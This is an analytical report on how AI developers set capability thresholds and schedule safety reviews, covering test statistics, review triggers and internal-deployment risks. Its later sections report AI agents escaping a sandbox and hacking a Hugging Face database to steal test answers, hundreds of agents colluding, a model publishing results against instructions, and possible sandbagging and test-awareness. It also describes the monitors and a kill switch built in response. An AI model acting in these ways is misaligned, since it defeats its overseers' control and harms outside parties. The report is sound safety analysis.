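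Google DeepMind has one cyber level, which it calls critical. It has two levels in biology because in April 2026 it added "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. The table paraphrases both companies' wording.

| Level | Biological and similar weapons | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, tracked | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant but not severe harm | None |
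| Google DeepMind, critical | Helps the same attackers enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice |
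| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a threat with no human intervention | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and executes a novel attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal |

Google DeepMind and OpenAI use the word "critical" for different levels of capability. Google DeepMind's critical level for biology is about attackers with modest resources, which makes it much closer to OpenAI's High level than to OpenAI's Critical level. Two models with the same abilities could therefore carry different labels, so readers need to know which company's scale a "critical" label comes from.

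OpenAI seems to have kept its wording for the Critical level until at least November 2026. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian news report, uses the same terms to explain the rating of GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security specialists. It also gives scores on ExploitGym, a test of the ability to exploit software flaws. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI rated High, scored 32.1%. Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical, scored 42.4% and 48.5%. OpenAI bases its decision on all the available evidence, not on one score, so these results don't imply a cutoff between 32% and 42%.

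Some of the most impressive evidence doesn't exactly match the threshold's wording. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. That shows great skill, but the Critical level requires the model to work without human intervention, and these totals don't show how much of the work researchers did.

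### Ruling an ability in and ruling it out

A developer needs different evidence to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one. The simplest way to rule an ability out is to find a step that an attacker must complete but can't complete alone, and show that the model doesn't help with it. For instance, if a model can't answer the troubleshooting questions that a novice would ask, there is little reason to pay for a laboratory trial.

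Answering the same questions correctly does not show that a model has the ability, because it may still fail to get a beginner through weeks of practical work. In many cases, therefore, a model passes the inexpensive tests but nobody has demonstrated the danger.

Even a clear failure may prove less than it seems. If a model fails a task n times out of n, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is

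1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 26%. After a hundred failures and no successes, the limit is 3%. An attacker who could make a hundred attempts at a 3% success rate, and could recognise when one had worked, would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. That matters a lot for hacking, where attempts are often quick, and less for laboratory work, where each attempt may take weeks.

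In cybersecurity, testers can let the model carry out the dangerous act inside a closed environment. OpenAI used this kind of test to move from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding on Astra. Biologists cannot ask novices to make a real pathogen, so their evidence usually neither rules out the capability nor confirms it.

Under the cannot-rule-out rule, the developer in that case must act as if the model had the ability. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and OpenAI did so with Astra in August 2026. Google DeepMind has written the idea into the definition of one of its tracked levels, "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches that level if it can learn enough about its setting, and get around basic oversight well enough, that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

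OpenAI's written policy is less explicit. Its section on threshold decisions relies on "holistic judgment" and lets the Safety Advisory Group order more research, but sets no default for evidence that remains inconclusive. Elsewhere, OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before any formal decision.

The argument for the rule is that it makes the developer restrict a model when its abilities are uncertain. Without it, a company that tested badly would have less reason to restrict its model than one that tested well. However, nobody can rule out an ability with complete certainty, so the rule's strictness depends on how much proof is required. A developer that demanded near-certainty would have to apply its strictest protections to almost every model it made, while one that accepted a few failed attempts to elicit the ability as proof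 of its absence would hardly ever have to apply them.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The best direct evidence on the biological threshold comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Both groups had the same four-hour lesson in using such models.

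The participants then spent 39 four-hour sessions, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, trying to complete laboratory tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The assessors did not know which group each sample had come from.

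Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The group with AI did somewhat better on the individual tasks. It had the higher success rate in four of five, including growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), where it also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the group with AI had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. They then pooled the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%.

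This trial can't prove that the models were below the High threshold. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer people succeeded. At the rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By a standard approximation, a 90% chance of detecting it would require more than 400 people in each group.

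The trial doesn't show that the models had crossed the threshold either. A benefit of 1.4 times is the middle of an estimate whose range includes some harm, and neither company has specified how large an uplift must be to matter. A simple calculation shows why that is hard to specify. If N groups attempt an attack each year, each with a chance p of succeeding without AI, and AI multiplies that chance by u, the expected number of extra successful attacks per year is

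N × p × (u − 1)

Suppose that N × p is 0.01, which means one successful attack per century without AI, on average. An uplift of 1.42 then adds about one every 240 years. If N × p is 0.1, the same uplift adds about one every 24 years, and an uplift of 2.62 adds about one every six. These values of N × p are invented. The result depends on N × p as much as on the uplift, and no laboratory trial can measure N × p. The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't lead more groups to try.

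Two other limitations of the trial exaggerate the danger of a real attempt: the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to build, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. But the models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case because both the tools and people's skill with them are improving.

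Results from on-screen tests are very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet also attempted four of the problem sets, and novices with AI outperformed them on three. The whole interval is above the laboratory trial's, but the two studies measure different things, since a person can answer a written question correctly and still contaminate the cells.

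Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because videos can show them what to do with their hands. This suggests that written tests in a threshold review are better at ruling out an ability than at confirming it.

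Before the results came in, specialists and experienced forecasters overestimated both the novices and the models, predicting success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Reviewers rely on such expert judgement when test results are unclear.

### Why a test may give the wrong answer

A test can underestimate a model if the testers do not bring out its full ability. OpenAI tries to prevent this by using the model's most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and, if necessary, a version that hardly ever refuses. It also recommends fine-tuning the model for the test if it plans to publish the weights, since attackers could do the same. But OpenAI still regards a single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in the world. Google DeepMind also warns that others may put much more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than it puts into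 assessing them.

The biology studies show that people can leave much of a model's ability unused. Zhang found that models working alone often did better than novices working with them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the group with AI never uploaded an image for the model to examine. But neither the amount of text people exchanged with the models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted who would succeed at growing cells. These studies measure what ordinary novices achieve, and a determined attacker who is good at prompting might achieve more.

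Once every new model passes a test, the test also can't show that a model lacks the capability. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, for example, so OpenAI couldn't tell how much further the model's ability went. OpenAI then used newer flaws, but these will also end up in training data. Biology tests have the same problem. Leading models already outperform experts on tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, according to Hong and colleagues.

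Developers then have to rely on slower studies, whose results may be out of date by the time they are published. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues reported the results in February 2026. During the trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and the organisers added both models to the trial.

A less familiar problem is that a model may recognise a test of ability and deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI has made sandbagging a research category. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, its framework calls for testing methods that overcome it or a conservative upper estimate of what the model can do.

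A model might also behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built tests with a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the assigned task. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. On a test of this kind, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in less than 1% of cases, compared with about 5% for its predecessor, according to The Insider. The newer models may be better behaved or better at recognizing the test, and the scores alone can't show which. The Insider adds that OpenAI is still concerned about this and tries to make its tests resemble real work.

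These tests measure what a model is inclined to do, whereas capability thresholds depend on what it can do. Recognising a capability test mostly helps a model appear less capable than it is. It can pretend to be unable to break into a browser, for example, but it can't fake a successful break-in. A success is therefore fairly safe evidence of an ability, provided that the model didn't memorise the answer. Failure is less convincing evidence that the ability is missing, because the model may be sandbagging or the testers may not have elicited its full ability.

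### Which harms get a threshold

OpenAI tracks a capability under its framework only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm is on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could cause the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
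- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

The Forum's list is similar but omits measurability. OpenAI considers biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research to meet all five criteria. It considers nuclear weapons extremely dangerous but does not think they meet all five. It argues that a developer can't fully study them outside a classified setting and that fissile material is hard to obtain, so it keeps them in a research category with no High or Critical level. Google DeepMind includes nuclear threats in the same domain as biological ones.

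Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that such a policy covers only specific, named and measurable dangers. Dangers that nobody foresaw or can test for have no threshold. OpenAI partly addresses this by promising to develop threat models and tests for the capabilities in its research categories. But a threshold without a test would be hard to enforce, because the developer could always claim that its model hadn't reached it.

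The companies disagree most clearly about manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 because it did not fit the criteria and, in OpenAI's view, many of its problems need society-wide solutions. OpenAI addresses persuasion through rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind has a critical level for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, reasonably resulting in additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind would require a safety case before releasing such a model publicly, while the same ability would not trigger a review under OpenAI's framework.

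Neither OpenAI nor Google has a threshold for discrimination. It would probably fail the "net new" criterion, since lenders and employers discriminated long before generative AI. OpenAI separately studies bias in its products and how they affect users' emotional well-being, and Google has other policies for risks outside its framework.

Users' dependence on a model for company or advice also fits the criteria poorly, because it builds up over months and a developer can change the product in the meantime. It has no obvious capability threshold either, because a fairly weak model might make a lonely person dependent, and the harm depends on who uses the model and for how long. A trigger based on use would suit this risk better. Microsoft's reviews already work this way for systems that carry a significant risk of psychological harm, and a developer could also hold a review when many of its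 users start spending hours a day with a chatbot.

OpenAI's criteria count only harm to people and economic damage, so they exclude the welfare of the model itself. A developer that wanted a threshold for preventing model suffering would have trouble defining one, because researchers do not agree on which abilities, if any, would show that a model can suffer. A model's own statements are weak evidence, because it learned to talk about feelings from human writing.

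## How far capability can move between two reviews

A threshold test measures a model's capability on one day, with the tools and prompts the testers used. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. How soon a developer should test again depends on how fast capability grows, so a trigger that isn't tied to capability may start the next review far too late.

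The main criticism of version-based triggers is that a version number only records a company's decision about what to call a product, and a model's abilities can grow while its name stays the same. This happens when the developer trains the model further after pretraining, connects it to tools, lets it reason for longer before it answers, or finds better prompts. Version-based triggers can also come too late, because a company usually settles on a name when it is preparing a launch, and by then the model already has whatever abilities the review is supposed to find.

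All of this can clearly happen. How much it matters depends on the size of the gains.

### Gains without retraining

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques that improve a model after its initial training. They included new tools, better prompts, scaffolds, methods of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. To compare such different techniques, they converted each one into a "compute-equivalent gain":

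CEG = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the original model, and C′ is the compute a developer would need to train a model that does equally well without the technique. In one case, researchers trained a "verifier" to grade 100 attempts at each mathematics problem and pick the best. A model with 6 billion parameters and the verifier outperformed a model with 175 billion parameters and no verifier. The larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26.

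| Technique | Worth in training compute | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 times, on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to think step by step | More than 9 times, on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold that explores and revises solutions | More than 10 times, on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
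| Verifier | More than 26 times, on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training on human instructions and preferences | More than 3,900 times at following instructions, nothing on many other tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques improved performance as much as training with more than five times the compute would have. Sometimes it was enough to give a model more attempts. A coding model with 300 million parameters and a million attempts at each problem beat one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand attempts, although the larger model took about 100 times as much compute to train.

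These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the papers they relied on often compared models whose developers had not used their compute efficiently. Inventors of a technique also tend to report the benchmarks on which it does well. A huge gain may only mean that extra training hardly helps on a particular test. One calculation, for fine-tuning combined with majority voting in mathematics, gave a gain of 1.2 million times. Many gains are also narrow. A calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the gains don't multiply, so two techniques worth five times each would probably be worth less than 25 times together. A follow-up, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to project future gains but concluded that this would require data from new experiments, including some on tests of dangerous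 abilities.

Scaffolding appears to help less as models improve. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports 72 runs in which a strong model wrote a scaffold for a weaker one without changing its weights. The tasks involved working out what other people believe and want, sometimes when one of them is lying. The weaker models improved a lot, but the gains shrank as the model receiving the scaffold got stronger, because it had fewer mistakes left to correct. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that in machine-learning engineering, an elaborate search procedure helped weaker models, while stronger ones did as well or better with a plain coding setup. The paper's explanation is that post-training has already taught the stronger models much of what the scaffold used to supply.

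Davidson and colleagues had found that larger models often benefited more from these techniques. Both findings could be right if a model needs some competence before it can use a technique, but gains little from it once training has taught the model to use it by default. Much of the gain would then move from the scaffold into the weights, where a rule about new models is more likely to catch it.

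Scaffolds may still matter for strong models on other tasks. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) argues that a model may be able to carry out every step of a scaffold but unable to represent the whole computation in its own weights. The paper's experiments use nested brackets and Sokoban, a puzzle game, which are very different from hacking or biology, but they are still a reason to test models both with and without scaffolds.

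Some later gains are also easier to anticipate than others. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes a model more reliable at things it could already do from training that extends what it can do at all. A rise in a test score doesn't show which has happened. But if the model already had the ability, reviewers might have seen it succeed occasionally in an earlier test. Anthropic relied on this in its 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten attempts, because it thought somebody could probably improve such a model easily. If later training creates the ability, the earlier test may show no sign of it.

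### The lag formula

Suppose that ability doubles every T months. During a wait of D months it grows by a factor of

2^(D/T)

If T is 4 and D is 6, the factor is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. A model at half the dangerous level at one review could be at about 1.4 times the dangerous level by the next.

The formula needs a measure on which doubling means something, which rules out most test scores, since a score of 80% can't double. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) provides a suitable one. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering and research. Its estimate of the doubling time depends on the period it looks at:

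| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | In 6 months | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (METR, 2019 to 2025) | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
| 131 days (METR, since 2023) | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 6.9 times |
| 4 months (the example above) | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 2.0 times | 4.2 times | 17 times |

The choice of period matters more when reviews are further apart. The fastest rate gives about twice as much growth as the slowest over six months, and nearly five times as much over twelve months.

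The wait between reviews can also be longer than the policy suggests. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether six months of improvements had accumulated since the last full assessment. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post, argues that the company should simply have promised a full assessment at least every six months. If a check came three months late, a capability measure that doubles every four months would have grown by a factor of 4.8 instead of 2.8.

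A trigger based on effective compute fixes the amount of growth and lets the wait vary. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, a k-fold step takes

ln k / ln g years

If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, it quadruples in about six months, roughly six weeks sooner than at the ninefold growth in Anthropic's example. The formula gives the time between reviews, but nobody has established how much more dangerous a model becomes when its effective compute quadruples.

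### How large the margin has to be

An alert threshold has to leave room for more than the wait between reviews. In the worst case, a model finishes a review just below the alert threshold, and the developer notices nothing until the next one. The tests then take time, and so does building the safeguards. If the wait is W months, the evaluation takes E months and the safeguards take S months, the capability threshold must be higher than the alert threshold by a factor of

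M = 2^((W + E + S)/T)

With six months between reviews, one month of testing and five months of work on safeguards, a year passes between the last reassuring result and working safeguards. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in that year, so the alert threshold has to be one-eighth of the level at which the danger begins. For a danger that begins at 40 hours, the threshold would have to be 5 hours. At METR's fastest rate it would have to be 2.3 hours, and at the slowest it could be 11.

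The formula assumes that the developer keeps making the model stronger while it runs the tests and builds the safeguards. If the developer stopped once the tests were complete, or had the safeguards ready in advance, the margin would have to cover only seven months and could be about 3.4. If it held reviews every three months instead of every six but still built the safeguards afterwards, the margin would have to be 4.8. With these numbers, preparing the safeguards early therefore reduces the margin more than doubling the number of reviews does.

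Anthropic's 2023 policy had a margin of this kind. It required tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for a sixfold buffer between the tests' trigger point and the level of concern, so that training could continue during the tests. A full fourfold step would leave a factor of 1.5, which would last about two months at ninefold growth a year. That is enough time for testing but not for five months of safeguard work. Anthropic dealt with this by promising to pause training if the tests showed warning signs and the protections weren't ready. To continue training during the safeguard work as well, it would have needed a buffer of about twelvefold.

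Unforeseen techniques could also use up the buffer. A technique that improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would use most of a sixfold buffer on the tasks it helps with. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a buffer even after testing with the best available techniques. They add that a developer could use a smaller buffer if it monitored how customers used the model and blocked risky modifications, which it can do only while it controls access.

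In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee who worked on the policy wrote that there had been "significant under-elicitation" in the company's tests, but that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. The same mistake would be much more serious with a model close to a threshold.

The margin is hard to turn into a test score. Nobody knows, for example, how many points on a biology test correspond to an eightfold margin in time horizon. A very wide margin also creates a lot of extra work, because models have to go through full assessment when they are still three doublings away from danger. Some developers would respond by making the full assessment less thorough.

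### Uncertain rates and sudden jumps

METR's numbers are less precise than the table suggests. Its confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, so growth over six months could be anywhere from 2.2-fold to 3.3-fold. When METR changed its set of tasks, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR has timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more.

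*METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates that time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. At the tenfold rate, time horizons grow by a factor of 3.2 in six months, compared with 1.7 at the threefold rate.

Growth can also be very uneven. METR puts the time horizon of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and that of GPT-4o at 5 to 6 minutes in May 2024. A doubling time of four months would have predicted an elevenfold increase over those 14 months, but the horizon less than doubled. In April 2025, 11 months later, OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model with a horizon of about 120 minutes. That was at least a twentyfold increase, while the same doubling time would have predicted less than sevenfold. Other reasoning models came out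 in between, so the increase didn't happen all at once. An eightfold margin would still have been far too wide in the first period, and too narrow in the second for a developer that tested only GPT-4o and then o3.

OpenAI describes a more abrupt change in mathematics. It had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and solutions began to appear one after another when it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. A formula based on average growth would not predict such a change. More frequent testing would have revealed it sooner but would not have made it predictable.

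### Trying the triggers on past models

The period between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is a useful test because OpenAI's main version number rose only once in 29 months. Before it rose, METR's time horizon increased 35-fold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 121 minutes for o3. GPT-5 then reached 214 minutes. Measured in doublings, about 86% of the growth came before GPT-5. On METR's older set of tasks, total growth is less than half as large, but the share before GPT-5 is almost the same, at 88%.

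The table below applies simple rules to this period, assuming OpenAI fully reviewed GPT-4 at launch. The rules are illustrative, and OpenAI may not have used any of them.

| Trigger | Rule | When a review would have fallen due | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version number | A new whole number | August 2025 (GPT-5) | Nothing |
| Any major named model | A launch under a new name | November 2023 (GPT-4 Turbo), May 2024 (GPT-4o), September 2024 (o1-preview), December 2024 (o1), February 2025 (GPT-4.5), April 2025 (o3), August 2025 (GPT-5) | Which smaller models and updates would count |
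| Calendar | Every six months | September 2023, March 2024, September 2024, March 2025 | Which unreleased models OpenAI had at each date |
| Training compute | Four times GPT-4's | Impossible to reconstruct | OpenAI has not published the compute |
| Effective compute | Four times GPT-4's | Impossible to reconstruct | The baseline curve and OpenAI's internal scores |
| Benchmark | Four times the time horizon of the last reviewed model | After May 2024, and by April 2025 at the latest | The exact date, since METR's comparison has no figure for o1-preview or o1 |
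| Perplexity | A clear fall below GPT-4's score | Possibly February 2025 (GPT-4.5) | Whether the fall was large enough |

A rule based on the main version number does very badly here. Counting every major launch works much better and would have required a review of o3 when it came out.

The calendar rule gives four reviews before GPT-5, but their value depends on whether OpenAI had to test unreleased models. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, so a review in March 2025 could have included it. A review of only released models would have missed o3 by a few weeks, and the next review would not have been due until September.

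The growth formula probably gives too many reviews for the effective compute row, because it assumes steady progress in pretraining and OpenAI's perplexity scores show little of it in these years. At fifteenfold growth, the formula puts reviews in about September 2023, March 2024, September 2024 and April 2025, and at ninefold growth it gives three. Under Anthropic's definition, which applies to the pretrained model, the trigger might have fired once or not at all. Mowshowitz notes one exception to the standstill in pretraining, GPT-4.5, a larger model. A perplexity trigger would therefore probably have started a review of GPT-4.5 but not of o3.

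The benchmark rule catches the arrival of reasoning models. However, once OpenAI had reviewed o3, the rule would not have required another review until a model reached a time horizon of 484 minutes, and GPT-5 was well below that. Even a rule that required only a doubling would not have triggered a review of GPT-5 on METR's central estimate. The confidence interval for GPT-5 runs from 117 to 480 minutes, so it includes both no improvement on o3 and an almost fourfold one.

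This row also benefits from hindsight. METR published its method only in March 2025 and has since revised the scores. A developer in 2024 would have had to choose another benchmark without knowing which one would later seem the most informative. Waiting for outsiders to measure a model also causes delays. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR may measure a model some time after its release and may skip some releases.

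### The case for version-based triggers

The same history supports version-based triggers fairly well, as long as they cover more than changes to the main version number. Because a launch is public and involves no measurement, a company that skips the review can't blame a measurement error. The trigger also costs nothing to run.

Large gains also tend to come with new models. In METR's data, the model mattered far more than the scaffold, the software around it. When METR moved to new testing software, GPT-4o's time horizon on the same tasks fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's fell from 94 to 78, factors of about 1.5 and 1.2. The difference between GPT-4 and o3 is a factor of 35. The comparison probably understates what a scaffold can do, because METR was replacing its software, not trying to maximize each model's performance. Still, together with the evidence that elaborate scaffolds do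 little for strong models in machine-learning engineering, it weakens the idea that most dangerous progress now happens without any change to the model.

The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests that models with small, predictable improvements can go through lighter testing, while large, rapid gains call for earlier and more thorough evaluation.

Developers can extend the rule to major updates, but then they have to define "major". If it means a large gain in ability, somebody has to measure the gain, and the trigger is no longer simple to apply or easy to check. A simpler rule would treat every new set of weights that goes into use as a new version, whatever the company calls it. An auditor could check this by comparing digital fingerprints of the files, without testing ability. The rule would cover models that get further post-training under an old name, the case where the criticism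 of version numbers is most convincing. A company that fine-tunes its models every week would have many versions, so the first check for each would have to be short and automatic.

The defence works best for a model that stays under the developer's control and goes on sale soon after training. It is much weaker when a company uses a model internally for months before launch, or when customers can add tools and use far more computation on each answer. Counting new weights doesn't address these cases, so a calendar trigger or a rule about tools and access has to cover them.

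Reviews can also miss capability gains in older models. *AI4AI at Test-Time* found that a strong model can write a scaffold that brings a weaker one closer to its own level, so launching a new model can make an older one more capable without changing the older model's weights. The experiments didn't involve weapons or hacking, and the weaker models still had trouble with the hardest problems. But a developer reviewing a strong new model could, with little effort, ask it to write scaffolds for its predecessors and then rerun their tests. A version-based trigger would not require this, because the predecessors have not changed.

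## Reviews during training and before internal use

A review before public release comes too late for what a model does during training, testing and internal use. In reinforcement learning, a model may run programs, use tools and attempt the same long task thousands of times. In a test of its hacking ability, it attacks computers. The developer's staff may then use the model for months before any customer does, with the model having access to the company's own systems.

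Accidents during in-house testing of an AI model can spread over the internet and hurt outsiders, which rarely happens when manufacturers test other unfinished products. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares such accidents to a new plane that crashes on a test flight and kills people who were not on board.

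Some dangers arise before a model is released. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public product's guardrails, so a malicious employee or a thief could get hold of a more dangerous model than any customer can buy. A model that writes its developer's research code could also tamper with experiments or hide inconvenient results. This risk is more speculative than theft, but it would affect the next model long before that model's release review.

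Outside testers have not always finished testing a model before a company's staff start using it widely. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer reports that outsiders completed tests for hacking, scheming and situational awareness before broad internal deployment, while another reports that outside tests finished only afterwards.

### The Hugging Face incident

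In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models included versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable unreleased model. Transformer reports that they cheated by leaving their isolated environment and breaking into a Hugging Face database that contained the answers to the test. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

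METR's investigation, reported in August, found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, and that stealing the answers was a secondary aim.

The models were still undergoing the kind of test that a release review depends on, so OpenAI had not skipped that review. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during development only at the Critical level. Astra, which had no part in the attack, was the first model to get that rating, in September. A release review would also have covered the product with its safeguards on, which shows little about what the same model does with them off.

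A review before the test could have examined whether the environment was strong enough to contain these models, but it might have reached the wrong answer if it relied on OpenAI's estimate of what they could do. According to Pachocki's account in Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated the model's capabilities.

OpenAI had disclosed a different failure the day before it announced its part in the attack. An unreleased model, known since May for its mathematics, had posted its benchmark results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, despite an instruction to keep them private. OpenAI withdrew the model. IT Brief UK describes what appears to be the same case. OpenAI built new tests from the incidents, changed the training because the model retained instructions less reliably during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session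 and can pause it. It then restored some access.

OpenAI found that tests worked better when they resembled the long sessions in which the model had gone wrong. This is a problem for a review held before internal deployment, because some of the best evidence comes from internal deployment itself. A developer could reduce the problem by first giving the model to a few employees with limited access, then holding a second review before everyone gets it.

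After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work over the next two months, partly because of the attack and partly because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

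| When | What OpenAI stopped | What it required or introduced |
|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | Some frontier work in which models could run code or use the internet | Sandboxes, isolated networks and continuous security tests |
| From August 7 | Astra work that fell short of the new security standard | Isolated test environments, limited network and tool access, better protection for the weights, and monitoring |
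| August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning to prepare models for deployment, and the largest planned run until August 28 | Closer monitoring of reinforcement learning for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| From September 20 | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, for 11 days | Additional safeguards |

The August pauses were gates in the strict sense, because the work could restart only when it met a standard. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that Astra's workloads stayed on hold until staff fully moved them to the new controls. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said that people could not proceed until the training runs met the requirements, however long that took.

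The new monitoring checks every token and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI tested it on recorded activity from the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have been plenty of time to stop them. But OpenAI developed the system after the attack, knowing what had gone wrong, and a replay can't show whether a person would have understood the alert and acted on it.

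Containment failed again on September 20, when a model in training got limited access to the internet despite the stricter controls. This time, OpenAI's monitors flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going.

The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites, and reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. This condition is vaguer than the list of security controls that Astra's workloads had to meet in August.

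OpenAI has since built a "Control Room", which can stop further output from a research model within 35 seconds of an order. It acts through the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team having built its own off switch.

### OpenAI's three stages

On November 18, OpenAI described what it now does at each stage of a model's lifecycle and in the safety reviews a model must pass between stages.

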